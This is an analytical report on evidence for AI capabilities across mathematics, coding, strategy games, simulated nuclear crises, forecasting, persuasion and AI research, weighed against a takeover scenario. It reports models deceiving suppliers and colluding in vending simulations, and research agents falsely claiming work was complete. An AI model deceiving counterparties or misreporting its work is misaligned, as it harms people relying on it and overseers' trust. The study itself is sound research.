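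*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) studied 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reverted did not rise. This is evidence against the view that AI merely produces bad code faster. However, developers can meet such a target by splitting their work into smaller changes, and a firm reverts only the changes whose faults it notices. The study also counted changes rather than finished products, so it is compatible with the much smaller rise in releases.

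### Research mathematics

In mathematics, success on tests carried over to real work. Models first did well on school and competition problems with known answers, then solved problems that had defeated professional mathematicians for decades. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved within six months during a wave of AI results, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four.

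This is strong evidence of generalisation, because a model can't have memorised a proof that nobody had found. The results also go beyond counterexamples, which a long search can sometimes find without much insight. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade.

By this one measure, AI systems together did more in half a year than all mathematicians had done in three decades. That comes close to Bostrom's standard for a superpower within a single field, although his standard requires one system to surpass everyone else. It also shows that people were far from the limit of what is possible in mathematics.

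### Whether checkability explains the difference

Proving a theorem is a checkable task, meaning that someone can score the result quickly and reliably. Developers can therefore train a model by rewarding it automatically each time it succeeds. Checking also helps when people use the model. If each attempt at a problem has a 1% chance of success, 500 independent attempts have an over 99% chance of producing at least one correct proof, and a proof checker can find it. Without a checker, the user has about five correct proofs among 500 and no way to tell which they are.

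Code can also be checked, yet maintainers rejected much of the code that passed its tests. Automated tests cover only part of what a maintainer wants from a change, whereas a correct proof is all a mathematician wants from an open problem. The same comparison applies to persuasion and strategy.

| Work | Quick check | What the check leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Solving an open mathematics problem | A proof checker or an expert reader | Whether the problem was worth solving |
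| Changing a program | Automated tests | Readability, fit with the rest of the project, whether users want it |
| Persuading someone | A survey straight after the conversation | Whether the new view lasts and changes what the person does |
| Winning a game | The final score | Whether the skill works outside the game |
| Carrying out a ten-year plan | None | Nearly everything |

Checkability is probably only one of several causes. AI companies have spent heavily on mathematics and programming, and both fields have a large written record. A mathematician can also prove a theorem without permission from colleagues or customers, and an open problem is stated completely, whereas a manager may leave details out of a request by assuming that everyone knows the project. These advantages tend to occur together, so the evidence can't show how much each contributes.

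METR's November update included tasks that depend on judgement, such as designing new AI evaluations. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the models' evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Yet METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Models therefore seem to be improving at work that is hard to check too, but nobody has a reliable measure of how fast.

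Developers could train a model to be persuasive by measuring how far people's stated opinions move during a conversation, and there is good reason to expect fast progress on that measure. The same training would not necessarily produce lasting changes of mind or changes in behaviour, and the effects may be much smaller outside the laboratory.

Strategy ranges from games that a system can practise against itself to ten-year plans that it can't rehearse. Several steps in Bostrom's takeover scenario are closer to the games, because their results are easier to check. An attempt to break into a computer either succeeds or fails, and a scheme to earn money makes a profit or a loss within weeks. The long-term plan that connects those steps is much harder to check, and success at the individual steps is only weak evidence that a system could devise the plan.

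## Strategy tested in games, simulated businesses and forecasting contests

Researchers can test the skills that go into a long-term plan, even though they can't test the plan itself in advance. A company that wants to open shops in another country over the next five years, for example, has to guess how local rivals will respond, predict whether tariffs will rise, and decide how much to invest before it knows either. It also has to keep to the plan through hundreds of small decisions, and change it if the first shops lose money. Each existing test covers some of these skills.

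| Test | What the AI does | Skills it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Diplomacy | Makes alliances and fights for territory against six other players | Modelling opponents, choosing under uncertainty |
| Unfamiliar games | Works out the rules by playing | Adapting |
| Simulated nuclear crises | Threatens, bluffs and attacks as the leader of a nuclear power | Modelling opponents, choosing under uncertainty, adapting |
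| Simulated vending business | Runs a vending machine for a year | Keeping to a plan, adapting |
| Forecasting contests | Gives probabilities for real events | Predicting events |

### Diplomacy and unfamiliar games

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players each command a European power. They negotiate in private, then reveal their moves at the same time, and nothing forces them to keep their promises. In 2022 Meta's program Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of players who played more than one game.

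Cicero could have won by negotiating well or by moving its pieces well. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) tested which it was in two dozen games between Cicero and people, with over 200 hours of human play. The researchers converted the players' messages into a formal notation that separates talk about moves from other language. Cicero consistently outplayed people, but it was poor at deception and persuasion. A machine can therefore be excellent at strategy in a game without being good at persuasion.

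Cicero was poor at deception partly by design. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Meta set Cicero's messages to match its plans, so it generally didn't lie. The same work quotes Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero, on Diplodocus, Meta's program for a version of the game without negotiation. Diplodocus repeatedly found strategies that experienced players would avoid, such as playing Germany, traditionally a land power, mainly with fleets. Zijlstra adopted some of these ideas. This is one player's account, but it suggests that expert players had been some way short of the best possible play.

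Cicero needed specially built components and a lot of training on human games. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) cites a 2024 collection of strategy games in which no general-purpose language model matched people, and GPT-4 sometimes did worse than random play. In the 2025 work, ordinary language models played the full game of Diplomacy, including negotiation, without special training, and larger models did best.

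A little training on Diplomacy helps a language model a lot. *DipLLM* (2025) trained a model further on the version of the game without negotiation. In each test game, the model played one power against six copies of another program. It won 22% of its games against opponents that included Cicero, whereas seven equally good players would each win at most 14%. Every program played without the look-ahead search that makes Cicero stronger. The opponents were all programs, so the result doesn't show how the model would do against people.

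Diplomacy's rules are fixed, and a language model may have read decades of published games and advice on how to play. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark avoids this problem by placing AI agents in games they have never played and scoring how efficiently they learn the rules. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* listed the leading scores in August 2026 as 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 99.9%.

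This is strong evidence that AI can now learn how an unfamiliar system works by acting and watching the results, a skill strategists need when forecasts fail. But a game's rules stay the same while the player learns them, whereas a human rival who notices the player's new tactic will change their own tactics in response.

### Simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes a simulation in which opponents respond to each other. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

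In every turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next action. It then announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one, and only the model whose action was replaced could tell that it was an accident.

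| Model | Wins–losses without a deadline | Wins–losses with a deadline | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 8–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 6–6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 4–8 |

The totals are weak evidence of which model is the best strategist, because a model no better than its rivals would win at least 8 of 12 games about 19% of the time. The apparent effect of deadlines is less likely to be luck. If deadlines made no difference, GPT-5.2's six losses would include all four of its games without a deadline only about 3% of the time. However, each deadline was part of a particular scenario, so, as Payne acknowledges, something else in those scenarios may have contributed.

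The models predicted each other fairly well as long as none of them changed its behaviour. In games without a deadline, Claude's predictions were off by 85 points on average on an escalation scale that goes up to 1,000, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. Claude also managed its reputation by matching its actions to its announcements 84% of the time when little was at stake, but once a crisis turned nuclear, it usually acted more aggressively than it had announced.

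The models' predictions failed badly when an opponent departed from its earlier behaviour. On turn 11 of a 12-turn game, Claude had a large territorial lead and interpreted GPT-5.2's restraint as weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won. On the last turn of another game, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2 often failed to do what it announced, and predicted a purely conventional mobilisation. GPT-5.2 instead chose a large nuclear campaign, which the accident rule turned into all-out nuclear war.

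Eight of the 30 available actions were concessions of some kind, but no model chose one, even when it was losing. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and the accident rule twice escalated an attack or threat by GPT-5.2 to all-out nuclear war.

Payne's experiment had no human players, so it can't show how the three models would have fared against a competent diplomat. Payne cites an earlier study by Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) that compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were more aggressive, but this is a difference in style rather than skill. The rules of Payne's game also reflect statecraft poorly, because a player could win by launching a nuclear strike on the last turn and never face the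 consequences.

### A year in business

Crisis games last a few dozen turns at most. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* tests whether a model can keep to a plan for much longer. The model starts with $500 and has a simulated year to build up a vending-machine business. It chooses and orders stock, sets prices, negotiates with suppliers and pays daily fees. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, some suppliers try to exploit the model, some deliveries arrive late or not at all, and customers demand refunds. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over several runs.

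In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with $15,515, about 31 times its starting money, followed by GPT-6 Sol with $14,428, Claude Opus 5 with $11,182, Grok 4.7 with $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 with $9,235. But Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy could earn about $63,000, four times GPT-6 Astra's total. This estimate doesn't come from a person running the simulated business. If it is roughly right, bad luck can't explain most of the shortfall, and the leading models can run the business for a year but don't come close to running it as well as possible.

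Newer models don't always earn more. Opus 5.5 made about $1,950 less than Opus 5, but the difference may be luck, since the margin of error on Opus 5's score alone is about $2,100. Whatever improved between the two versions did not clearly help the newer model run this business.

All three models in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) deceived their suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories and misled suppliers about terms they had already agreed to. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for. Grok 4.7 kept quiet when it received the same shipment twice, and made this a written policy.

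In another version of the test, the models run competing machines at the same location. GPT-6 Sol won three of four such games, and the three models did not collude. An earlier group did collude, as Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes. In that contest, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 could email each other under pseudonyms. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it.

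It is hard to say whether such behaviour is good strategy. Cheating a supplier can be profitable in a simulation that ends after a year and has no courts. Real suppliers, including those that serve AI-run shops, could demand payment in advance, warn other businesses or sue. A test that leaves out these responses rewards short-sighted plans. Researchers also test whether models deceive the people who oversee them, but those tests are more about a model's motives than its skill at strategy.

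### Forecasting against superforecasters

Forecasting contests use real events, so nobody has to simulate the world. Many use the Brier score, on which lower is better. For a forecast of 80%:

- if the event happens, the score is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04
- if it doesn't happen, the score is (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64

Researchers average this over many questions.

Tests on past events are quicker, but a model may already know the answers or find them online. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, discusses a system that scored 0.108 on such questions, against 0.111 for superforecasters. The system's developers found leaked answers in 1.65% of its search results, which might be enough to explain such a small difference in scores.

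ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, avoids leaks by using only questions about events that haven't happened yet. Some questions come from prediction markets, such as whether a particular law will pass. Others are generated automatically from databases on subjects such as the economy and armed conflict, and are about whether a number will rise or fall.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported in October 2025 that the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101 and superforecasters scored 0.081, where lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave every event a 68% chance would score about 0.10 if all the events happened, and one who gave them 72% would score about 0.08. Models were improving by about 0.016 a year, so the institute expected them to match superforecasters in late 2026.

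They did so slightly early. In April 2026, superforecasters still led clearly on market questions, by 80.3 to 75.8 on a scale where higher is better, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. AI systems matched them on database questions in May. In July, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. It uses several language models, which search for news, break each question into smaller ones and combine their answers.

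The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* compares this to a race that the superforecasters left two years ago. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the result, but the institute itself acknowledges that its estimate becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

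Another weakness of market questions is that ForecastBench gives forecasters the market's current price. By August 2026, it had tested 527 forecasters, including many versions of AI systems. Dominus found that 442 had done worse than the market price and that none had clearly beaten it. At the usual 5% threshold, about 26 would appear to beat it by luck alone, so the analysis required stronger evidence than usual. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest to beating the price. Their parity on these questions may therefore partly mean that both stayed close to it.

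### Live contests with human forecasters

The forecasting site Metaculus runs tournaments in which AI systems, or bots, and people answer the same questions during the same period. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) analyses the spring 2026 tournament, in which ten professional forecasters and the bots answered the same 99 questions, on subjects from elections to Tesla's deliveries. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts so that the bots couldn't copy them. It chose the ten bots for the AI team by their results on other questions, which made it less likely that they had only been lucky.

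The tournament compares the two teams by the logarithm of the probability each gave to what happened. On a yes-or-no question, a score of −20 could mean that the professionals gave the actual outcome a 60% chance and the bots gave it 49%. A score of zero means the teams did equally well.

| Season | AI team's average score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
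| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer result, which Wilson (2026) published on 1 December in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, was very nearly a tie. The best people still had an edge as individuals, with four of the ten professionals beating every bot, down from nine in the spring.

Adding more bots did not help. A team of all 274 in the summer tournament scored −12.08, because the weaker ones pulled down the average. In the spring, teams of two to ten scored around −2, compared with −4.51 for the best single bot. Averaging forecasts therefore helps when it combines a few good forecasters that make different errors.

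AI has done even better in the Metaculus Cup, an open contest for people and bots. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that a bot from the company Preseen came third in spring 2026, and that bots held five of the top ten places in the summer cup on 20 August, including first. In September, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported that an AI had won the cup for the first time. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, nonetheless considers these cups closer to exhibition matches than to strict head-to-head tests.

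Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting, and these results don't yet refute them. Two near-ties in a row would be expected if AI could not get much better than people, but also if it was in the process of overtaking them, and the bots had been far behind a year earlier.

### From forecasts to plans

de Neufville attributes AI's success mainly to the amount of research it can do. In half an hour, a language model can do research and analysis that would take him a week. Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. He thinks human judgement is still generally better, but that forecasters often rely on judgement only because a full analysis would take too long. He also finds that AI forecasters are sometimes overconfident, make mistakes with probability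 and miss connections that other forecasters would notice. This matches an argument for digital minds, that more thinking and wider reading can make up for weaker judgement, at least where the relevant facts are public.

A strategist, however, has to decide which questions to ask, while in a contest someone else chooses them, and most have an answer within a few months. Decision-makers also need to know why something is likely and what would change that likelihood, which they can't learn from a single probability. De Neufville expects AI to be useful here, because it can answer many detailed questions about alternatives that a human team wouldn't have time to answer.

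Those answers are much harder to score. If the company with the foreign shops faces ten decisions with three options each, it has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible plans. It can carry out only one, so nobody will learn how the others would have turned out. Forecasting contests also use events that the forecaster can't influence, whereas a strategist's own actions change what rivals do. An AI could forecast elections and tariffs better than anyone and still choose a poor plan, which such a contest would not reveal.

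## Persuasion tested in controlled experiments

Persuasion is much easier to test than long-term planning, because a conversation takes minutes and researchers can measure a person's opinion as soon as it ends. Most experiments follow the same design. Participants rate their agreement with a political statement on a scale from 0 to 100. Researchers then randomly assign them to a conversation with a persuader or to a control group, which usually chats about something unrelated. Afterwards, everyone rates the statement again.

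Suppose average agreement rises from 45 to 58 among people who talked to the persuader, and from 45 to 47 in the control group. The persuader's effect is then 13 − 2 = 11 percentage points. Subtracting the control group's change removes changes that would have happened anyway, for example because people answer a question differently the second time. An 11-point effect could come from everyone moving a little or a few people moving a lot, so it doesn't mean that 11% of people changed sides.

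### Why the early studies disagreed

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies that compared AI with human persuaders, with 17,422 participants in total. The overall difference was a Hedges' *g* of 0.02 in the AI's favour, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. Hedges' *g* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread (standard deviation) of the scores, so 0.02 is half a point on a 100-point scale if the standard deviation is 25 points.

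The individual results differed by more than chance would explain, and the studies also used different methods. The AI models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In seven of the 12 comparisons, people read a single text instead of having a conversation. Some studies measured support for a policy, while others measured whether people followed advice in a quiz or how effective they found a message.

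Hölbling and colleagues found that model, format and subject made no clear difference when examined separately. Together, the three factors accounted for 82% of the variation between studies, and conversations appeared far more persuasive than single texts. But the researchers fitted five effects to only 12 results, and their results also implied that GPT-3 was more persuasive than GPT-4. They warn that the combined analysis may have fitted noise.

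Two of them later helped build an AI system that does meta-analyses, and gave it much the same question. *AutoSynthesis* (Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system included eight studies and found a *g* of 0.14, a small but statistically significant advantage for AI. One of the eight did not belong, because it measured which messages people preferred rather than whether the messages changed their minds. The system's question also allowed comparisons with control texts that were not human attempts at persuasion. The average therefore depends heavily on which studies go into it, and neither figure is much evidence about newer models.

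### AI against expert persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared newer models with much better human persuaders. They ran four preregistered experiments (they recorded their plans before collecting data), with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. The first three experiments measured opinions on ten British policy proposals. A website matched each participant with an AI or a human persuader, without revealing which, and the two typed to each other for a median of 14 minutes. The researchers instructed the AI models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to argue using facts and evidence.

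The weakest human group were ordinary online workers. A stronger group came from a four-round tournament among 1,154 other workers. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten proposals, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had held a median of about 10,000 conversations for various causes in their careers.

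| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (pp) | AI's lead over them (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament-selected laypeople | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's average effect in the first two experiments was 13.9 points. The highest estimate for any individual human was 9.9 points, though the method pulls each person's result towards the group average because nobody had many conversations. Without that adjustment, three of 318 individual results were significantly better than the AI's average. If everyone had been exactly as persuasive as the AI, chance alone would have produced about 16 such results.

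The AI was also better at winning over opponents. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34% across the human groups.

For the coaching, 43 debaters returned for two four-hour sessions. They could argue with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and see what it would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations. They then made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their effect rose by only 1.0 point, which may be luck. Measured within each experiment, the AI's lead shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1. (The 4.6 in the table is lower than 6.0 because it comes from an analysis that pools three experiments.)

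### What happened when the AI had to slow down

The AI normally replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore tested a restricted AI that wrote 55 words on average and took 92 seconds. The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with a difference of 0.0 points (confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

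The restriction cut the number of checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants rated the restricted AI about 12 points lower on its arguments and on how much they had learned from it. Their ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood by the AI fell only about half as much. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After the analysis adjusted for the number of claims, AI and people showed no statistically clear difference in persuasiveness.

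This is good evidence that the AI's advantage came from the quantity of information it supplied. The random assignment shows that speed and length together caused the advantage, but it can't separate their effects or show that the factual claims were what mattered. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular person, or it might just look like a stronger case.

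The number of claims also doesn't fully explain persuasiveness. The coached debaters made about 1.6 more claims than before, a 54% rise to only four or five per conversation, yet they were as persuasive as a restricted AI that made about 12. People apparently persuaded more with each claim than the AI did, although the study didn't show how.

### A narrower ability than social manipulation

Bostrom's concept of social manipulation includes modelling people as well as rhetoric. Someone who knows exactly what will persuade a listener needs fewer words, so if the AI had won by understanding people better, it should have kept some of its lead when it had to write short messages.

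Other experiments also found little benefit from tailoring arguments to the person. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) gave some models the participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and gave others demographic and political details too. This increased persuasion by 0.43 points on average and never by more than 1 point. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

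The experiments therefore support a narrower claim than Bostrom's, that AI can very quickly give a willing reader many relevant arguments. They are weaker evidence that AI can't read people, because a few facts from a questionnaire reveal less about someone than months of correspondence would, and the models in the expert comparison had instructions to rely on information.

Even the narrower ability could be powerful. An AI trying to persuade someone has no reason to write slowly, and Bostrom listed speed among the advantages of digital minds. But the advantage is smaller in speech. At 150 words a minute, a 294-word reply takes about two minutes to say aloud, and few people would listen that long without interrupting. The AI also already writes faster than anyone can read, so a superintelligence that wrote a thousand times faster would gain nothing from the extra speed in a single conversation.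 To be more persuasive, it would have to choose better arguments or understand people better.

### Model size, training and accuracy

The growth models of AI research lack a figure for how much persuasion improves as AI does. *The Levers of Political Persuasion* comes closest to providing one. Its three experiments tested 19 AI models on 707 political issues, with 76,977 participants in total. Hackenburg and colleagues found that each tenfold increase in the compute used to train a model added about 1.6 points to its persuasive effect.

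If that trend continued, a thousandfold increase in compute would add about 4.8 points. That would make a model with an effect of 10 points about 50% more persuasive, which is a small gain for so much compute. The trend is clearest among open models that the team had trained for conversation in the same way. Among the most advanced commercial models, size was not reliably related to persuasiveness.

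Later training made more difference. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points, more than the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase in compute. The team also trained a model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. The persuading model then wrote at least 12 candidate replies at each turn and sent the one predicted to change the person's opinion most. This raised the persuasive effect of a small model that can run on a laptop from about 6 points to 9, the same as one version of GPT-4o.

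*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from an experiment in which 835 people read texts on ten issues. Training a small model on persuasive arguments made it more persuasive, while GPT-4's texts did no better than neutral ones. Developers can therefore train models to be more persuasive, at least as measured immediately after people read the texts.

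The most persuasive methods also tended to make models less accurate. In the 2025 experiments, an instruction to supply facts and evidence was 27% more effective than a plain instruction to be persuasive, but it cut the share of accurate claims from the newer version of GPT-4o from 78% to 62%. David Rand, one of the researchers, explains in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that a model that needs a huge number of facts eventually runs out of good ones. The false claims seem to have been a side effect, since telling a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive.

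Participants were poor at noticing false claims. In the 2026 comparison with experts, how strongly people felt that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05).

### Elections

According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), Rand and colleagues also ran an experiment before the 2024 US presidential election, in which they assigned each of 2,306 Americans to a chatbot that argued for either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. Polskie Radio reported that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards Trump. These effects were about four times as large as those of video advertisements in earlier elections.

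The effect on opponents was larger among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, at about 10 points. In a smaller American experiment on legalising psychedelics, Smithsonian Magazine reported a shift of roughly 10 to 14 points. Opinions of Trump and Harris were probably harder to shift because most Americans already had firm views about both.

Voters who warm to a candidate often don't change their vote. News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find* reported that about one in 25 participants in the United States, and one in ten in Canada and Poland, changed their stated voting intention. Participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them and had agreed to talk to it, whereas a campaign has to get voters' attention first.

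### Petitions and donations

Researchers can observe some actions directly. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI models asked British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and the treatment of pigs. Signing meant entering a name and email address on a separate website and agreeing to receive emails. The two experiments had 14,779 participants in total. Conversations with the AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first and 19.7 in the second, compared with a control group.

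Changing opinions and prompting action were different skills. Across 15 combinations of model and instructions, the correlation between the effect on support for a petition and the effect on signing it was only 0.05. Giving facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures. It added 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for the best strategy, which let the model combine all the others. The amount of information therefore can't explain the effect on signatures as it explains changes of opinion.

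The AI changed opinions mainly among people who did not already support a petition, but it increased signing mainly among those who did. In Bostrom's scenario, the system needs people to help it, so getting sympathisers to act may be more useful than changing minds. Signing a petition is a much smaller step than secretly helping an AI.

Unlike the petition study, the fourth experiment in the comparison with experts included human persuaders. Participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. Their persuader was either Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain what a donation achieves, or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers increased it by 6.6 pence.

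Hackenburg and colleagues did not include a slowed-down AI in this experiment, so nobody knows whether speed and length explain the AI's lead here too. The canvassers also had to type, and some of their skill may depend on being heard or seen.

### How long the effects lasted

In the 2025 experiments, 36 to 42% of GPT-4o's persuasive effect remained a month after the conversation. For the American election experiment, News Central TV reported that about one-third remained.

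In the longest follow-up, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026. In the three experiments on opinions, 2,782 people responded, five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI was still ahead by 1.5 points.

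The fading probably slows over time. If an effect shrank to 40% of its size each month, only about 1% would be left after five months and almost nothing after ten, but 14% of the AI's effect remained. This comparison is rough because the one-month figure comes from other experiments with an older model.

When participants in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers still had a detectable effect on how much they gave. A single conversation might therefore influence a vote held soon afterwards but have little effect on one half a year later. These experiments did not test whether regular conversations would maintain or increase the effect.

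### What the experiments did not test

None of these experiments tested whether an AI could persuade people to do something that would seriously harm them. Giving away part of a £1 bonus costs little, and the donor may be glad to give it. So the results don't contradict Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI will not be much better than trained people at persuading anyone to act against their own interests. An ethics committee might not allow a test with much higher stakes.

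The persuaders were also strangers to the people they talked to. Friends, doctors and colleagues can draw on years of trust, so an AI that is more persuasive than a stranger might still be less persuasive than they are. But an AI that someone consults every day could also build up trust.

Every conversation was between one persuader and one participant, but groups make many important decisions. Suppose five officials must all approve a request that each initially opposes, and the AI has a 48% chance of winning over each one, as it did with opponents in the policy experiments. If their decisions are independent, all five will agree only about 2.5% of the time. In practice the officials would talk to each other, which could help the AI if the first one it won over persuaded the rest, or hurt it if a sceptic persuaded the others to refuse.

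Finally, nobody argued the other side. In the 2025 experiments, almost 30% of the AI's claims were inaccurate under the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions. A well-prepared opponent could expose such errors even if the listener would have missed them. An opponent could also accuse the AI of bias. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that ChatGPT was less persuasive at correcting people's misconceptions about economics when they perceived it as politically biased. The opponent might also use AI. If two parties in an election had equally persuasive models and reached the same voters, much of the effect on the result could cancel out.

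## AI research skill tested in controlled experiments

A political party that wanted a more persuasive AI model than its rival's would need AI research to build it. Bostrom's argument from indirect reach also depends more on skill at AI research than on any other skill.

Epoch AI has listed more than sixty AI research tasks in six categories. The controlled experiments mostly test four kinds of work: engineering (writing code and running experiments), choosing which experiments to run, inventing methods, and judging whether the results are good. AI systems are now strong at engineering and choosing experiments, but much weaker at invention and judgement.

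### Engineering

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the main question from each of two unpublished papers to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the personas that language models can adopt. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is working on data unlike its training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to run the model, additional credits for AI chips, and internet access.

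The agents did the engineering without human help, except for a bug in the software connecting the model to its tools. They ran hundreds of experiments, and when four rented machines kept crashing because of a missing system directory, an agent found and fixed the fault. Nine of 11 collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

Code that runs may still not do what the write-up claims. *Into the Unknown* (2026) tested nine agents on research problems from 15 papers, and the agents produced 135 submissions. The write-up did not match the code in 90 of them, the reported numbers contradicted the evidence in 85, and the agents falsely claimed in 68 that some work was complete.

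### Choosing experiments

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested skill at choosing experiments separately from skill at programming. They wrote eight new research tasks, on subjects such as selecting training data and making a model resist malicious prompts. In each task, a person or an AI model acted as the researcher and described an experiment in words. The same coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, always wrote the code, ran the experiment on a single high-end chip and reported the results. The researcher then read the report and designed the next experiment, until the experiments had used 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours had passed.

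Every researcher worked with the same coding agent, which was not told whether it was working for a person or a model. Differences in results should therefore come from the researchers' choice of experiments and the conclusions they drew, rather than from programming skill. Opus 4.8 did about as well when it did both the research and the coding itself, so splitting the work does not seem to have distorted the results.

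Jaffe and Sherburn measured efficiency by the chip time a researcher needed to reach a given score. If the best expert used all 40 hours and a model reached the expert's final score after 20, the model was 40/20 = 2 times as efficient. If the model finished below the expert, they looked up when the expert had passed the model's final score. If that was after 10 hours, the model was 10/40 = 0.25 times as efficient.

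Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The comparison was demanding because the 24 experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, at least two of them attempted each task, and only the best expert attempt counted. The model's figure is an average over six attempts per task. Each attempt cost $282 for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert.

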